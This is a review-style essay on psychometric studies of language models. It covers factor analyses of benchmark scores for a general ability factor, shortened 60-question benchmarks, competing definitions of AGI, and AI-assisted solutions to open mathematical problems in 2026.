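Gignac and Ilić applied the reliability part of this programme in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), shortening three widely used benchmarks to about 60 questions each. The short versions remained highly reliable. People could realistically complete tests of that length, which would allow direct comparisons with machines. But developers may still have trained their models on a short, reliable test, so its questions aren't necessarily new to those models.

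### General intelligence as shared variance

Gignac and Szodorai use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the shared variance in the scores of many AI systems on varied tests, whereas most people use it for an AI system that is about as capable as a human, or one that can handle many kinds of task. They modelled their definition on the general factor of intelligence, g, which researchers have found at all levels of human ability and in dogs, deer and orangutans. They reasoned that if a general factor doesn't require human-level ability in animals, it shouldn't in machines either.

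Invented scores can show the difference. Suppose three weak systems score 5, 10 and 15 on a language test and 10, 15 and 20 on a mathematics test. The correlation is perfect, because the ranking and spacing are the same on both. Three much stronger systems score 90, 95 and 95 on language and 95, 90 and 95 on mathematics, which gives a correlation of −0.5. On these two tests, only the weak group shows the pattern that Gignac and Szodorai would look for. Real studies need many systems and more tests, but adding the same number of points to every system's score would still leave the correlations unchanged.

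No single system can therefore show AGI in this sense when tested alone, but researchers can score each system on the general factor and compare the scores. Gignac and Szodorai regarded early studies, including Ilić's preprint, as tentative evidence for such a factor, but thought "artificial general achievement" might describe it better. Ilić and Gignac then adopted the neutral term "artificial general ability" (AGA) because the debate about achievement was unresolved. They also had no spatial tests, which they considered necessary to demonstrate true AGI.

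In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the same psychology to measure an AI's level of ability. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Their test covers ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

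Gignac and Szodorai had recommended that computer scientists adopt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Hendrycks and colleagues did so, but their definition doesn't require a general factor, so they can score one system without testing any others. If every system scored 100%, they would conclude that AGI had arrived, while a researcher using Gignac's definition would have no differences to correlate. Their definition is more useful for judging how capable a machine is, but a total score can't show whether abilities rise and fall together across machines, which is the question Gignac's definition addresses. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally. More than half of GPT-5's 57 points came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where training on similar material is hardest to rule out.

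### Novelty and the mathematics of 2026

Gignac and Szodorai based their conclusion on the systems of early 2024. Since then AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős using ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on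 20 November.

Nobody had found these solutions before, so no training set contained them. Memorised answers and leaked test questions, two of the main reasons for distrusting AI test scores in 2024, therefore can't explain the results. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by finding a single exception to it.

For Gignac, however, a task isn't novel just because its answer is unknown. DD and SF also memorised strings of digits they hadn't seen before, but he classes their performance as expertise because they had practised that kind of task for hundreds of hours. His condition rules out having seen the questions, practised similar problems or learned effective strategies beforehand. Language models learn from a lot of published mathematics, and Nautilus reports that newer ones also learn by trial and error, so on a strict reading they almost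 certainly fail this condition.

A mathematician who proves a major theorem has usually spent years on related problems, but few people would conclude that the proof took no intelligence. The strict condition that nobody has practised suits an IQ test, because the test can't compare people fairly otherwise. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular accomplishment required intelligence. A better guide is the evidence that made Gignac distrust practice, which shows that the benefits of practising one task don't transfer to others.

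People who train on digit span can't even transfer the skill to letters, but this model applied what it had learned across most broad areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was human and already published, so the solutions weren't invented from nothing, but Sauer noted that mathematicians are also said to rely on a few tricks they use repeatedly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, went further and wrote of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

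Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed almost all of the October results to a single AI agent working from a single prompt. That suggests that nobody guided the model's strategy step by step, the way the programmers of the Tower of Hanoi system in effect did. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained. A mathematician worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it harder to say how much of that proof to credit to the models.

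The results only partly meet the operational definition. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof, which is about as objective as scoring can get. But a collection of open problems isn't a standardised test given to different systems under the same conditions. The case for intelligence is stronger under the abstract definition, which requires only a novel goal. Anyone who argues that the best systems show mere achievement would have to count a broad mathematical education as practice for the test, and most human mathematics would then be achievement too. The results don't show equal ability outside mathematics. GPT-5 had already scored full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

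Gignac appears not to have commented publicly on the 2026 results. Warne (2025), the chief scientist of the IQ-testing company Riot IQ, recommended a video interview with Gignac about human intelligence and AI in an article arguing that artificial intelligence "isn't a type of intelligence at all". Warne's view goes further than Gignac and Szodorai did in 2024, since their definition allows a machine to be intelligent, provided it can solve problems that are new to it.

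## What did he find when language models were analysed like human test-takers?

Researchers can apply Gignac and Szodorai's definition of AGI by checking whether a factor analysis of language models' scores finds a general factor. The analysis treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest in an IQ battery.

Two analyses came before Gignac's own. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The researchers settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and the largest explained only 33%. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse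 at language modelling (r = −0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

The three factors correlated with one another, though, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the higher-order model. The sample of 29 language models was too small to settle this. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards. In a preprint from the same year, Ilić analysed 1,232 language models and reported one factor that accounted for 85% of the variance.

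### Choosing the models and tests

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were slight variations of one another, so they used an algorithm that groups near-identical cases to cut the sample to 2,680. They then dropped one duplicate and the models that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. Finally, they treated two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and about 20 single-character changes would turn one name into the other. This left 591 models. Two less strict samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

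They chose 12 tests, three for each of four abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model:

| Ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene), GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words), elementary mathematics |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three further mathematics scores |
| Reading and writing | Two history tests based on passages, Winogrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) |
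| Domain-specific knowledge | Three mixtures of subjects such as law, medicine and marketing |

Nine of the 12 scores came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU.

All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. But the structure Ilić and Gignac had predicted, with four abilities below a general factor, failed. For two of the abilities, the variance not explained by the general factor was negative, which is impossible.

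This may be because HellaSwag, which was supposed to measure fluid reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test, and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. Ilić and Gignac conceded that their reasoning tests were "at best, acceptable", so the failure may reflect poor tests as much as a real difference between models and people.

### The general factor

One-factor and two-factor models also fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model, in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also load on a narrower one. They let three pairs of tests correlate more than the factors implied, adding one of those pairs on the basis of the software's diagnostics. This version fitted acceptably on most measures, but they arrived at it by studying the data, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have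 been. The two larger samples don't provide an independent test, because all three samples come from the same pool of 2,415 language models.

Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81. The highest belonged to a mathematics score that combined algebra, statistics and econometrics. Multiplying the loadings of the strongest and weakest tests gives the correlation to expect if they share only the general factor:

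0.96 × 0.64 = 0.61

The mathematics score's lowest correlation with any other test was 0.61. Squaring the loadings gives the share of each test's variance that the general factor accounts for, which ranges from 41% to 92%. Tests that share the narrower factor correlate more highly. For example, two tests that each load 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the narrower one should correlate at 0.81² + 0.50², or about 0.91.

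The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the tests, compared with the 40 to 50% usually found in people. Omega hierarchical was 0.94, whereas in people it is usually in the mid to high 0.80s. A model's total score on this battery therefore reflects the general factor almost entirely.

Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54, so size accounted for a little over a quarter of the variance. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Only ten models were larger than that. Scores on the narrower factor did not improve beyond 15 to 20 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac cited earlier research showing that developers need to increase training text along with model size to get the most out of either.

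### Ability, or something else the tests share?

Ilić and Gignac suggested that models, like people, may differ in a general efficiency at processing information, but they used the neutral term "artificial general ability", which left open whether the models' scores reflected achievement instead. They also discussed a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In its harder version, a computer takes an IQ battery written by experts, and its programmers are not allowed to supply data for the questions. Ilić and Gignac thought that modern models might meet this standard to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train on benchmarks. This is generous, because developers can knowingly break that rule or let test questions into the training text by accident.

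The strength of the factor is less surprising given how reliable the models' tests were and how similar they were in content. Their median reliability was 0.97, while subtests for people are usually at 0.75 to 0.88. They were also all verbal or mathematical, and verbal subtests in the Wechsler scales correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60, more strongly than subtests in general. Ilić and Gignac noted that neither fact alone explains the models' average correlation of 0.73. The two together nearly explain it. If two verbal subtests correlate at 0.58 and each has a reliability of 0.80, the correlation without measurement error would be 0.58 ÷ 0.80, or 0.73, and tests as reliable as the models' would correlate at about 0.70. If the subtests' reliability is instead 0.88, as the Wechsler manual reports, that last figure falls to 0.64. The battery had no tests of spatial ability, short-term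 memory or speed, and adding them might have weakened the general factor.

Related models are another difficulty, because two models with quite different names can be retrained versions of the same base model, and the name comparison would keep both. The 591 models therefore contain less independent information than 591 people would, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. The correlations are not necessarily inflated, since copying every model ten times would leave them unchanged. But if a few large families differ mainly in overall quality, they can make the general factor look stronger than it would be among unrelated models.

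Training on test content could raise or lower the correlations between benchmark scores. Training a model on one benchmark's questions raises only that score, which weakens its correlations with the others. Training on material that resembles all the popular benchmarks raises every score at once. If only some developers do this, a general factor will appear that partly measures how much developers prepared their models for the tests.

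### Sixty questions instead of thousands

In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, Gignac and Ilić used the same 591 models to shorten Winogrande, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. Reliability, measured by coefficient omega, was 0.96 for the short Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two. Scores on the short and full versions correlated at about 0.90, and model size predicted performance on the short versions slightly better than on the full ones.

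A correlation of 0.90 is high, but if a short form and its full version measured exactly the same thing with reliabilities of 0.99, they would correlate at about 0.99. The short forms therefore seem to measure something slightly different, perhaps because the chosen questions are not typical of the whole set. They would work well for sorting models into broad levels of performance, but less well for ranking models with similar scores.

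Besides speed and the chance to compare models with people, Gignac and Ilić saw a benefit in parallel forms, which are different sets of questions that measure the same ability. Developers could replace a set once its questions leaked. A comparison with people could also show whether the same questions are hard for both. If they aren't, a model and a person with the same total score may have quite different abilities. The choice of benchmarks is now dated, though, because developers no longer routinely report HellaSwag or Winogrande scores for new models.

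### Is the general factor just model size?

The most direct challenge to Ilić and Gignac is an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Kearns argued that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, and that treating it as an ability makes the scores harder to explain.

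An ordinary factor analysis again gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between language models on this factor. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and converted the scores to a logistic scale, on which gains near the top count for more. If guessing is ignored, the conversion replaces a score p with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a rise from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41 and a rise from 85% to 95% is worth 1.21. Three smaller factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been illusory.

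Kearns's own results undercut this conclusion. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The conversion had therefore split the dominant factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie behind them.

In a simpler and more informative analysis in the thesis, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but three-quarters of it remained. It is also debatable whether researchers should remove the effect of size at all. If greater size makes models more able, removing its effect also removes some of the ability.

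### Is it progress over time?

Release date could create a general factor in a similar way. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, which is why IQ tests compare people of the same age. Newer language models also do better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac didn't adjust for release date, although their models were fairly close in age. In the sample of 2,415, the middle half of the models had appeared on the site within about 99 days of one another.

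*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covered a much longer period, with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive. Principal components tend to overstate a general factor, as Gignac had argued in 2015, so neither figure is directly comparable with his 66%.

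Krakauer writes in his paper that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. The 28 pairs come from a partly different set of eight benchmarks, whose correlations range from 0.42 to 0.96. His chart for the six shows 15 positive correlations, but the one between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge is only 0.04. The positive manifold holds in both sets, but the correlations are less uniformly strong than the range of 0.42 to 0.96 suggests.

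The "rise and fall" of the title refers to changes in the first component from one period to the next, on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributed the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped simply building larger models and turned to step-by-step reasoning and outside tools. However, the rise is based on only three models and the last stage of the fall on only four, and he acknowledged that four are too few to confirm a second factor. The best models were also approaching full marks on several benchmarks, and the reduced variation in scores could by itself make abilities seem less correlated.

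He also argued that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly an effect of the method. The component weighted the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test means lower ones on others. Five unrelated abilities would correlate at −0.25 after the same treatment. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science, however, still correlated at 0.59, which may point to a narrower reasoning factor.

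A larger study from August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), also found a link with release date. It used 421 configurations from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.79, and the usual statistical rule supported a single factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on that factor.

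Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The confidence interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the link between the factor and release date is much clearer than the effect of adjusting for date. Zhu also tried the logistic conversion that had split Kearns's dominant factor. In this sample it raised the first factor's share to 92%, so the conversion doesn't always split the factor.

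### New kinds of test

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also used Artificial Analysis data, covering 156 models and ten benchmarks. They found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The result supports Ilić and Gignac's finding with newer models and mostly different tests. It isn't fully independent of Zhu's result, because both use data from the same leaderboard.

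Haznitrama and colleagues took the strong factor as a sign that standard benchmarks are largely redundant. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The first used matrix puzzles like Raven's. In the second, models searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid boxes they had already ruled out. The third was a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changed without warning. The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks, as would be expected if there were a general factor.

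The picture version of the matrix puzzles was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, though with ten models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. These puzzles are close to the kind of spatial test that Ilić and Gignac had wanted before they would speak of true AGI. Models did better when the tests came as text, whereas people solved 81% of the picture puzzles and only about 44% of the text ones. A model's low score on the pictures may therefore reflect trouble reading images more than weak reasoning. The box-searching test doesn't fill the gap in memory testing either, because the models could see a record of their previous moves.

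Zhu tested whether a single general score is enough by predicting each benchmark from the other 11. For four benchmarks based on paid professional work or tool use, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight remaining benchmarks. Models therefore seem to differ in ways that one score doesn't capture, although the improvement was small and reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.
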